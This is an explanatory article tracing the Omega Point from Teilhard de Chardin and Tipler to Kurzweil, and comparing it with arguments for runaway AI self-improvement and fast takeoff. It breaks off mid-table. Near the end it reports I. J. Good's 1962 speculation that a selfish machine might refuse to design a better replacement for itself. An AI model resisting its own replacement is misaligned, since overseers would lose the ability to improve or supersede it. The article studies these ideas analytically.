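# The Omega Point and the Idea of Runaway Intelligence Growth in Arguments for Fast AI Takeoff

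## What the Omega Point, the singularity and fast takeoff mean

The Omega Point is a supposed final state of the universe in which complexity and consciousness reach their maximum. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) coined the term and thought evolution was bound to lead there. The physicist Frank Tipler later used it for a future he claimed to derive from cosmology, in which intelligent life manipulates the universe until its computing power tends towards infinity. *Omega Point*, an entry in the online Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (SFE), covers both versions and describes secular relatives of Teilhard's idea as central to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's futurism.

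A separate argument starts from the fact that designing AI takes intelligence. AI that became good enough at this work could speed up its own development. Some people expect the speed-up to be so great that machines would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months.

The Omega Point and these arguments about AI are connected partly by history and partly by a similar form. The historical connection is real but thin. Kurzweil is part of it, and according to SFE some writers have used "Omega Point" as another name for the technological singularity, a term explained below. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, cites a book by Tipler and John Barrow, but only in an aside on how long an immortal being might live. The similarity of form is easier to see: both describe a long slow ascent, a critical point, then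 a steep climb to a summit. This similarity is no reason to accept or reject the two ideas together. The argument about AI could be sound even if Teilhard was wrong about everything, and accepting it does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe in a cosmic summit.

### The main terms

The **technological singularity** is a supposed period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes too fast for people to foresee or follow. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge used the word in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first in print on the subject. His 1993 essay, and then Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), spread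 the term. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress going very fast, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. He thought this intelligence might come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

An **intelligence explosion** is a process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design even better ones. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which machines only think faster and so build faster successors sooner. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the speed explosion in 1985. Either could happen without the other. Vinge illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which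 might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight.

**Recursive self-improvement** means AI contributing to the research that makes the next AI more capable, with or without people involved. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining the concept in writings of 2001 and 2007. Yudkowsky required that a system improve its capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might go from general human-level ability to superintelligence, "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, though many readers picture one program rewriting its own code. The loop can run through a whole laboratory of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

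Others use the term more narrowly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes "full" recursive self-improvement as AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not met that standard in August 2026, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" can therefore be true in the broad sense but false in the strong one.

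**Takeoff** is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, calls a takeoff "soft" if it lasts years or decades and "hard" if it lasts minutes, days or months. "Fast takeoff" here means a hard takeoff. The slang word for it is "foom". The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length online in late 2008, arguing over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly.

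### How many things "singularity" can mean

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity" from the literature and names some of the people who use each.

| Meaning | What it amounts to | Names Sandberg attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
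| Self-improving technology | Better technology shortens the work of developing the next | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come to exist | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can predict what follows from what people know now | Vinge |
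| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays better and better but ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it starts to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | "Few, if any" |

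Some of these meanings are compatible, but others conflict. Modis uses "singularity" for the moment when acceleration ends, which is nearly the opposite of what most people take the word to mean. Superintelligence could arrive after slow, steady progress, without any acceleration.

The last row is the one critics like to attack. In mathematics, a "singularity" can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and Sandberg complains that readers have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assume everyone in it expects infinity. Hardly anyone does. The one possible exception in the survey is Tipler, whose version of the Omega Point has infinite information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. A clock would reach that moment after a finite time, but the minds inside the universe would live through an endless amount of experience first.

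Chalmers sorts the uses of "singularity" more coarsely. In a loose sense, the word refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable results. In a very strict sense, it refers to speed and intelligence going to infinity. Chalmers prefers a sense between the two, Good's intelligence explosion, which does not require speed or intelligence to become infinite.

The word "singularity" is still ambiguous. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both declared that the world was now in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed it only in the "foothills". Axios defined the word as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. In October, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in *Import AI 477* announcing that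 the singularity had begun. Clark meant that AI had started to speed up science as a whole, to the point where people would struggle to keep up. His claim is about acceleration, with a little of Vinge's prediction horizon mixed in, and does not depend on infinite growth or include a date by which AI will have far surpassed human ability.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that intelligence is heading toward some highest state. The second is that, past some threshold, growth in intelligence causes further growth. The third is that growth past the threshold is fast. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

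Tipler's Omega Point lies at the end of the universe's history, so it doesn't settle what AI will do this century. Someone could firmly believe in it and still expect research to stay as slow as ever for the next million years, with each discovery taking more work than the last, because that would leave plenty of time to reach it.

For the threshold, Chalmers provides a convenient case. The argument in the 2010 paper runs from human-level AI to AI smarter than any human, and from there to superintelligence. Each step carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. An outcome that people could choose to prevent is hardly a cosmic destination. As for speed, Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers did think that "within years" would be a reasonable guess, so this is no example of somebody who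 denies a fast takeoff. But the argument works without one, and a reader can accept it while expecting the climb to take forty years. (In a later reply to critics, Chalmers defines a singularity as a *rapid* increase in intelligence, which folds the third claim into the word.)

The more recent *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the threshold separately from speed. A system reaches the threshold when a small gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This condition does not depend on how many weeks or years each round of improvement takes.

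A person can reject the threshold and still expect very fast change, even though the third claim, taken literally, is about growth *past* the threshold. Hanson built an economic model of this kind in 1998, which Sandberg summarises. In the model, machines able to replace human workers get steadily cheaper. Little happens until they cost less than people, and then firms switch to them. Factories can make these machines as fast as customers want them, whereas people take two decades to grow up, so the economy begins to double in months instead of years. The changeover takes a few years. The model does not assume that a faster-growing economy makes technology improve faster.

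Sandberg also gives an even simpler version, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. Suppose it gains one point a year and all humans fall between 50 and 50.5. The machines look stupid for fifty years and then pass everyone within six months, even though their progress never sped up.

Separating these ideas matters when weighing evidence. A finding that AI tools speed up AI research is relevant to the threshold, but it does not settle how fast a takeoff would be and is not evidence about whether the universe is heading toward an Omega Point.

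### Four kinds of growth

These debates rely heavily on words like "exponential" and "runaway", which are often used loosely. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he also expected new minds to appear on ever shorter time scales, which does not happen with strictly exponential growth. The table compares four quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years, and gives the number of years each needs to reach larger sizes.

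| Growth | Rule | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 1 every two years | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 2,046 | Never |
| Exponential | Doubles every two years | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 | Never |
| Super-exponential, always finite | Doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 … years | 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 4.17 | 5.86 | Never |
| Finite-time-singular | Doublings take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.996 | 4 |

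Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so its doubling time is constant. It can be startling, but no point on the curve is special. The sharp bend that people see in an exponential chart depends on where the chart stops. Extending the chart from ten years to twenty and rescaling it to fit the page moves the bend.

Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. In the third row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, yet the quantity is finite on every date because the waiting times 2 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + … eventually add up to more than any fixed number of years. By the end of year ten, the quantity has doubled 82 times, an enormous but still finite increase.

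The last row is the extreme case of super-exponential growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the waiting times (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on) add up to exactly 4 years. The tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the end of year four, and the twentieth about two minutes before. The quantity doubles infinitely many times before year four ends, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. At each doubling, the quantity equals 4 divided by the number of years left.

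Chalmers recounts that Yudkowsky used this series in a 1996 article. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once AIs of human ability do that work on the computers they have improved, two years of work take one calendar year, then six months, then three months. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers adds that known physics would stop such growth long before it reached infinity, though perhaps not before machines far exceeded human speed and intelligence.

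The third and fourth rows are identical up to year three, so someone who had seen only the first two doublings could not tell whether the quantity would reach infinity a year later or never. The type of growth also doesn't determine how fast the quantity grows in practice. If the doublings took 200 years, 100 years, 50 years and so on, it would reach infinity in 400 years. A plain exponential that doubled every week would never reach infinity, but it would grow more than a quadrillionfold in its first year.

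## The Omega Point from Teilhard de Chardin to Tipler and Kurzweil

Teilhard de Chardin gave the fullest account of his Omega Point in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955). He wrote the book in Peking between 1938 and 1940, but his Jesuit superiors forbade him to publish it. It came out in France only after his death and became a bestseller.

### Complexity, consciousness and the round earth

Teilhard began with the history of matter. Atoms combined into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into animals, some of which grew large brains. He thought that complexity and consciousness rose together along this series. By complexity he meant how many parts a thing has and how tightly they are linked. He called the connection a law and extended it to simpler things as well as more complex ones. Even a molecule, he argued, must have a trace of consciousness too faint to detect, just as physicists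 assign a slow-moving body a change of mass too small to measure.

To explain why matter becomes more complex, Teilhard divided energy into two components. "Tangential" energy links a thing to others of the same complexity and is roughly what physicists mean by energy. "Radial" energy draws it towards greater complexity. The two reinforce each other. Particles with some free tangential energy form a more complex arrangement, which raises their radial energy, and the extra radial energy brings about a further arrangement.

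This is a feedback loop and may sound like the ones in arguments about AI, but it does not predict how fast complexity should grow. Teilhard remarked on how many different thoughts people get out of one slice of bread, and he gave up on finding a fixed ratio between the two energies, since any amount of radial energy could go with as little tangential energy as you like. He also admitted that his scheme seemed to break the law of conservation of energy, and replied that the excess became noticeable only at very high levels, such as human society. Even if one accepts that reply, it is hard to think of a measurement that would count against the loop.

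Human beings mark a change of state on this scale. They not only know, as animals do, but also know that they know, a power Teilhard called "reflection". With reflection, deliberate invention began to take over from the long trial and error of evolution. He used "noosphere", a word he had coined in 1925, for the layer of thinking beings that then spread over the planet, on top of the layer of living things.

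Successful groups of animals usually split into more and more species, but humans have remained a single interbreeding species. This difference between the noosphere and the rest of life mattered a great deal to Teilhard. The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the English edition, cited about 8,500 species of birds and over half a million of insects for comparison. Human groups do drift apart, but then they meet again, marry, trade and borrow each other's ideas. Teilhard called this convergence.

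Teilhard thought that the shape of the earth forced people together. On an unlimited surface they could have kept spreading out, and perhaps no civilisation would have formed, but on a globe they eventually run out of room. He dated this compression from the Neolithic age and argued that it intensifies itself, because each advance extends people's reach. A person's influence had once stopped after a few miles, but the railway, the aeroplane and the radio let it extend everywhere at once, so the earth was in effect shrinking while its population grew.

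The effects of crowding could compound because doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of possible exchanges between them. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Teilhard offered no such formula, and most possible exchanges either never happen or lead to nothing.

### Machines that multiply their own growth

In January 1947, less than a year after the public first saw the electronic computer ENIAC, Teilhard de Chardin added machines to his account of the noosphere in *The Formation of the Noosphere*. He argued that no machine has a lone inventor any more, because each comes out of all the others. Together, he wrote, machines tend to form one vast mechanism around the earth, "thus accelerating and multiplying their own growth". He singled out computers, which already handled hundreds of thousands of signals a second. He thought people underrated speed of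 thought, and expected it to revolutionize research.

Teilhard expected the researchers to come from the tens of millions of people whom machines were putting out of work. This unemployment alarmed economists, but he thought it absurd to push these people back into the factories. He argued that evolution had always automated an organism's lower functions to free the higher ones, as digestion runs by itself and leaves a person able to think. The energy that machines released should therefore go into research, which he expected to become humanity's main occupation.

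This comes quite close to recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with people involved, but it is still some way from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The "inventive core" of Teilhard's network is human thought, and the machines serve as organs of a collective brain whose cells are people. He expected the brain as a whole to grow more powerful, but he did not describe a machine that designs its own successor without human involvement. The passage in *The Phenomenon of Man* about the prospect that thought might "artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself" is about hormones and genes.

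A year after the noosphere essay, in *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, Teilhard de Chardin called this process a new phase of evolution. He was rejecting the common view that active evolution had ended when human beings appeared. In the earlier essay, he had compared the process to a rocket firing its next stage. Blind evolution had produced human beings, who would now use their knowledge of atoms, cells and heredity to carry evolution further.

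### The critical point and Omega

Teilhard argued that convergence can't go on for ever, because "every cone has an apex". Once enough minds are joined closely enough, humanity as a whole will reflect upon itself, as the first human being did. This second threshold of reflection is his critical point, and he thought nobody could see directly what lies beyond it. Mind would then detach from matter and from the planet, and come to rest on Omega. He called this the end of the world, by which he meant a fulfilment. He explicitly rejected "indefinite progress" as a description of the future.

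Teilhard's Omega is also more than the sum of the minds that arrive there. He gave it four attributes: autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence. He reasoned that it must already exist, because it draws minds together by love, and nobody can love something that will exist only in the remote future. He also thought it must survive the death of the planet, or all the effort would be for nothing. Teilhard held that union makes the parts of a thing more distinct, as it does with the cells of a body or with two lovers, so each person would become more fully himself or herself at Omega rather than dissolve into it. In the epilogue he identified this centre with the God of Christianity.

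In the noosphere essay, Teilhard allows perhaps "several million years" for humanity to become centred on itself. He expected progress to speed up over that time, but warned readers not to despair when little changed within a generation.

Teilhard considered whether humanity might leave the earth and set the idea aside for two reasons. The human body is so closely fitted to conditions on earth that he couldn't see it settling on another planet. He also thought an encounter with another thinking planet too unlikely to dwell on, because the ages of the stars are so long that two such planets would hardly ever be at comparable stages at the same time. He expected humanity to find its way out "in a psychical rather than a spatial direction". His theory supplies a third reason, which he did not spell out in that passage. If confinement produces the pressure that drives minds together, moving into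 open space would relieve it.

In the main text, Teilhard wrote that humanity must reach the goal, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". He accepted that comets, plagues and wars could end the species in theory, but felt sure they wouldn't, because thought has arisen only once on earth and the universe would be absurd if thought were lost. He was more careful in the postscript, written about ten years later. There he denied that success was necessary or certain, because chance and human freedom could both prevent it, although he added that large numbers of people make failure less likely. He noted that faith gives Christians a guarantee of success, but this lies outside the scientific argument.

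### Medawar's attack and the defence

The best-known attack on Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* came from the biologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize for work on how the body comes to tolerate transplanted tissue. His 1961 review, which had the same title as the book, opened with five of Teilhard's aphorisms and declared that most of the book was "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits". He added that Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because Teilhard had first taken great pains to deceive himself. *P B Medawar in 1960* (2023), a post on a zoology blog, describes the review as now deservedly more famous than the book.

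Medawar had two main complaints. First, Teilhard used words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors while relying on the authority they have in physics. Medawar suggested that radial energy, stated exactly, would amount to something like what communication engineers call information. Second, Teilhard reasoned from what people need to what will happen. One of the five aphorisms is almost enough to show this, since it says that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is "that it appears to us as vitally necessary". Teilhard relied on this principle in the book. He argued that thinking beings would lose the will to go on if they believed that everything ended in death, and he inferred from this need that not everything does, although people can need a thing badly and still not get it.

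Teilhard's biology relied on orthogenesis, the idea that lineages have a built-in direction that offsets the effect of chance. By the 1950s, most evolutionary biologists had given it up in favour of natural selection.

Teilhard's defenders have mostly defended only part of his theory. In his introduction, which predates Medawar's review, Huxley called the speculation visionary but based on a great mass of fact. But he preferred to call complexity a precondition of mind rather than its cause, and suggested treating Omega as a new state beyond which people cannot yet see, rather than a truly final one. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory, admired Teilhard as a religious thinker who had taken evolution seriously. Birx (1999), in *The Phenomenon of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, described Teilhard's interpretation as mystical and credited him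 with introducing the fact of evolution into modern theology.

Teilhard's preface asks people to read the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", so his defenders cannot answer Medawar by saying that he mistook a religious vision for science. A better defence of Teilhard treats his claims separately. Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, went through the 1947 essay line by line and connected it with current research. Much of what that essay describes is recognisable today, including worldwide communication, research by large teams and computers that speed up thought. A reader can accept all of this without believing in radial energy. Medawar's criticism applies to the further step from a connected humanity to a point outside space and time, and neither Huxley nor Birx supplied evidence for that step.

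### Tipler's collapsing universe

Tipler took the term "Omega Point" from Teilhard, as he acknowledged in 1989, but he changed nearly everything else about the idea and made it part of cosmology. He developed his version with the cosmologist John Barrow in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986) and then alone in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart (2008) summarises Barrow and Tipler's account of the future of life in a finite universe whose expansion eventually stops and reverses. Everything then falls together in a "Big Crunch", roughly the Big Bang run backwards. They thought life would spread outwards from the earth until it filled about half of the universe, at around the time the contraction began. The collapse would then supply energy for computing, and computing power would rise without limit until,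 at the final moment, the universe was an infinitely powerful computer. Tipler thought that a person is essentially a program that happens to run on a body, so this computer could also run everybody who has ever died, which he called resurrection.

The collapse takes a finite time by any clock, so how could infinitely many computations fit into it? They fit if the computers speed up fast enough. Let t be the time left before the end, and suppose that the computers' speed is k/t, where k is a constant. The number of steps they complete while the time left falls from T to t is then

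k × ln(T/t),

which grows without limit as t approaches zero. The same result follows without calculus. Say that the computers complete a million steps in the first half of the remaining time. In the next period, which is half as long, they run twice as fast and complete another million. The period after that holds a million too. There are infinitely many such periods before the end, so the total is infinite.

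A computer whose speed becomes infinite at the end may still complete only a finite number of steps. If speed grew as one over the square root of the time left, a million steps in the first period would be followed by about 707,000 in the second and 500,000 in the third, and the total over all periods would be only about 3.4 million. Tipler therefore needed to show that computing speed could at least roughly double each time the remaining time halved.

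Computation takes more energy as the universe collapses, because erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy proportional to temperature, and the temperature rises without limit. Tipler's solution was an uneven collapse, faster in some directions than in others. Radiation from different parts of the sky then has different temperatures, and machines can run on the difference, as a steam engine does. In simple models, when the universe shrinks to half its width, the radiation becomes twice as hot, so erasing each bit takes twice as much energy. The energy in the uneven motion meanwhile grows about eightfold, which is enough to erase about four times as many bits as before, and this number keeps growing with every further halving.

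Life in different regions would also have to stay in contact. In an ordinary collapse, light doesn't have enough time to cross the universe, and separate regions lose contact for good. Tipler wanted life to steer the collapse so that the universe contracted first in one direction and then in another, allowing light to cross it repeatedly. He thought this was possible because such a collapse is chaotic, so small early pushes have enormous effects later. If this worked, every place in the universe would remain in contact with every other, and all of history would end in a single shared point, which is why he called it the Omega Point.

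Tipler's scenario requires the universe to recollapse, and life to spread through it in time and control a chaotic process on the largest possible scale. Some kind of machine must also keep working at temperatures and densities for which physicists have no tested theory. Tipler's calculations show that infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time, but not that any machine could perform them.

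### Why Tipler thought it had to happen

Barrow and Tipler filled this gap with the Final Anthropic Principle, which goes further than the weak and strong versions. The weak anthropic principle, which is uncontroversial, holds that any theory of the universe must allow for the existence of the people who state it. The strong version holds that the universe must have properties that let life develop at some stage. The final version holds that intelligent information-processing must arise and, once it has arisen, will never die out. In a universe that ends at a finite date, "never" has to mean that the amount of processing is infinite.

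Steinhart reports that Tipler defended the principle by appealing to its beauty. Tipler argued that beautiful postulates are more likely to be correct than ugly ones, so the principle, being beautiful, is probably true. Steinhart calls this argument very weak, and its last step is an error. Even if beautiful postulates are more likely to be correct than ugly ones, both kinds could still be probably false, just as a lottery ticket with two chances in a million is more likely to win than a ticket with one but will still almost certainly lose.

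The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed *The Physics of Immortality* for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". He attributed this to an imagination unconstrained by the normal discipline of science and philosophy. He criticized the book for presenting a chain of speculation as if it were established physics. Ellis, a Quaker, did not object to religion or to speculation about the far future as such.

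Four years later, astronomical observations also gave reason to doubt Tipler's theory. Two teams used exploding stars called type Ia supernovae to measure how the universe had expanded, and found that the expansion was speeding up. The usual explanation is "dark energy", which pushes space apart. If it keeps its strength, the universe will never recollapse and Tipler's Omega Point can't happen. Steinhart wrote in 2008 that the evidence appeared to refute the theory. Tipler disagreed and proposed that life would end the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter for energy. This makes the theory depend on a further achievement by the beings whose survival it is supposed to guarantee.

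More recent work has reopened the question of whether the universe will collapse. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies from Arizona, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. Later that year a group at Yonsei University in Seoul argued in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* that astronomers had misjudged the brightness of supernovae by neglecting the age of the stars that explode. After correcting for age, the group found that the expansion of the universe is already slowing. Also in 2025, the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye developed a model in which the universe ends in a crunch about 20 billion years from now.

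However, an expansion that slows doesn't have to reverse, just as a rocket that leaves the earth fast enough keeps slowing without ever falling back. Weakening dark energy removes one obstacle to a collapse, but something must also pull space back together. In the model of Luu, Qiu and Tye, a negative underlying energy of empty space does this. Even if a collapse were certain, it would satisfy only the first of Tipler's conditions, and the new data give no evidence about whether life could fill the universe or steer its end.

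### From cosmology into futurism

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, took Tipler's cosmology seriously in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He was interested in the claim that physics permits unlimited computation, which would be true in the universe Tipler described. But he rejected Tipler's religious conclusions, arguing that an enormously capable computer at the end of time needn't be God or want to resurrect anybody.

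The roboticist Hans Moravec had already pursued similar ideas in *Mind Children* (1988), arguing that machines could scan human brains and run the programs they found there. He also speculated that superintelligent descendants might recreate people of the past by simulating them. Steinhart counts Moravec among the futurists who took up ideas from Barrow and Tipler.

Kurzweil's version reached the most readers. *The Singularity Is Near* divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed:

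1. Physics and chemistry, in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, in DNA.
3. Brains, in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology, in the designs of machines.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology, which begins with the singularity.
6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads from the earth and turns ordinary matter into computers.

Kurzweil's sixth epoch doesn't require a Big Crunch. He conjectured that intelligence would in the end prove stronger than the large impersonal forces of nature. Whether the universe collapses or expands for ever was, in his phrase, "a decision yet to be made". The epochs also lack a final state. Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves "inexorably" towards people's conception of God, yet never reaches it. Knowledge, creativity and beauty go on increasing but stay finite, so the ideal remains a direction of travel. (The equation with which he once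 modelled this growth is another matter, since it reaches infinity on a definite date.)

In essays from 2006 onwards, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber called the moment at which history seems to converge "Omega", in reference to Teilhard, and placed it at about 2040. He counts backwards from that date in human lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. Eight lifetimes before 2040 is the year 1400, near the start of printing in Europe. Sixty-four lifetimes lead back to the first civilisations, and 128 to the beginnings of farming. Going forwards in time, the gaps between great events halve each time, so infinitely many events would fit in before 2040.

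Schmidhuber doubted his own pattern. He pointed out that people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, which could produce such a list in any century. Only the name and the image of convergence come from Teilhard, who would not have expected the date.

### Do transhumanists use Teilhard's scheme without knowing it?

Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. Steinhart claims that many of them work within the structure of Teilhard's Omega Point theory without knowing where it came from. As evidence, he points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's detailed 2005 history of transhumanism mentions Teilhard only once, in passing.

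Part of the claim is well supported. Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard and said so, and later futurists read Barrow and Tipler. Steinhart's description fits anyone who picked up the idea from Tipler and never traced it further back.

The word "many" is harder to justify. Steinhart's main evidence is how closely Teilhard's stages match Kurzweil's epochs, but he produced much of that match himself. He says openly that he will sort Teilhard's stages into Kurzweil's six. He also replaces consciousness with computation throughout, because he considers the older notion obsolete. After these changes Teilhard naturally sounds like Kurzweil. (The replacement resembles what Medawar had proposed in 1961, when he translated radial energy into information, though Medawar meant it as a criticism.)

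Steinhart misreads Teilhard at one point. He reports that Teilhard saw information technology accelerating in "geometrical progression", and he detects an early version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But in the passage Steinhart cites, "all sorts of economic and cultural links" multiply in geometric progression. Teilhard was describing people who now wanted copper, oil, cinema and foreign news as well as bread.

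Silence about Teilhard isn't much evidence either, since futurists who had borrowed from him unknowingly wouldn't mention him, and neither would those who had borrowed nothing. A stronger test is to look for features so peculiar to Teilhard that someone else would be unlikely to invent them independently. His Omega already exists and attracts people by love, and his convergence depends on confinement to one planet. Kurzweil's account has neither feature, and it has intelligence spreading across the universe, which Teilhard thought hardly worth discussing. Both men describe stages of increasing complexity with a great transition near the end, but any believer in cosmic progress could have arrived at that alone. Good's reasoning about machines that design machines doesn't depend on such stages.

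Steinhart notes a large difference between Teilhard and Kurzweil. Teilhard expected technology to advance rapidly and bind humanity together, and Kurzweil's singularity corresponds to this stage. Teilhard's critical point comes later, when intelligence stops depending on matter.

Teilhard has also returned to discussions of AI through theology. In 2026 Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian who has written extensively about him, drew on his work in her response to the papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*.

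### The Omega Point and an AI takeoff compared

| | Teilhard's Omega Point | Tipler's Omega Point | Fast AI takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Crowding and communication press minds together, and Omega attracts them | A collapsing universe supplies ever more energy for computing | AI does the research that improves AI |
| Timescale | Perhaps several million years | Billions of years by the clock, but endless for the minds inside | Months or less |
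| End state | Humanity leaves matter behind and unites with God | Infinite information at a final moment | AI far beyond human ability, with no final state implied |
| Held to be inevitable? | "Infallible" in the main text, open to chance and freedom in the postscript | Yes, given the Final Anthropic Principle | No, many things could prevent it |

The mechanisms are less alike than their outlines. Teilhard's pressure comes from billions of people confined to one planet, whereas a takeoff could begin inside one company's data centres. In Tipler's universe, computing speeds up because the collapse supplies more power, and it would speed up even if nobody designed a cleverer machine. The AI argument depends on a better researcher producing a still better researcher. Teilhard includes this step only as one contribution to a wider process, and Tipler's calculation does not need it.

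An AI takeoff also differs from both versions of the Omega Point because it requires neither infinite computation nor an escape from time. Tipler's result fails if the number of computations is finite, however large, and Teilhard wanted a passage out of time altogether.

Arguments about takeoff differ most from Teilhard's and Tipler's in the direction of their reasoning. Teilhard and Tipler both started from an end that they thought the universe must have and worked back to the present. Teilhard thought the extinction of thought would make the world absurd, so he concluded that no comet would strike too soon. Tipler thought information-processing must never die out, so he concluded that life would manage to control the universe's collapse. Arguments about takeoff usually work forwards from causes that people can examine now, such as how much research an AI can do and how much each improvement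 yields. If the world runs short of computer chips, or the next discovery turns out to be ten times harder than the last, a takeoff may not happen, and no principle guarantees that such obstacles will be overcome.

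## What the threshold is supposed to be

Three years before he coined the phrase "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good described a machine that could set off runaway progress. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he argued that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

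Good thought science would develop explosively at this stage. In a note, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". A science that jumped to ten times its old pace and then stayed there would fit this definition. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He considered the possibility that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely.

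In his better-known 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned that certainty.

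Good's definition leaves out how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to design. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Or suppose each machine is 10 per cent better than its designer but takes twice as long to produce as the previous one. If the first successor takes a year, five generations take 31 years and raise the score from 100 to 161.

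*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even the idea that the process repeats is only implicit in Good's text. In 1962 Good had considered that it might not repeat, because a selfish machine might refuse to design a much better replacement for itself. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Vinge set the threshold lower in 1993, at any intelligence greater than human, and wrote that he would be surprised if it were crossed before 2005 or after 2030. He expected new minds to arrive faster and faster, and supported this with an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence might bring another such leap. But the analogy doesn't show how much harder each new mind would be to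 design than the last.

### Doing the research and gaining enough from it

"The threshold" can mean two things. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which AI can do the work of improving AI. A returns threshold is the point at which each round of improvement yields enough to make the next at least as quick. Good and Vinge described the capability threshold and more or less assumed the returns threshold.

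Suppose AI has taken over all AI research and needs 12 months to double its speed. It can then do twice as much work in a month, but the next doubling may need more work because the easiest ideas have been used. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
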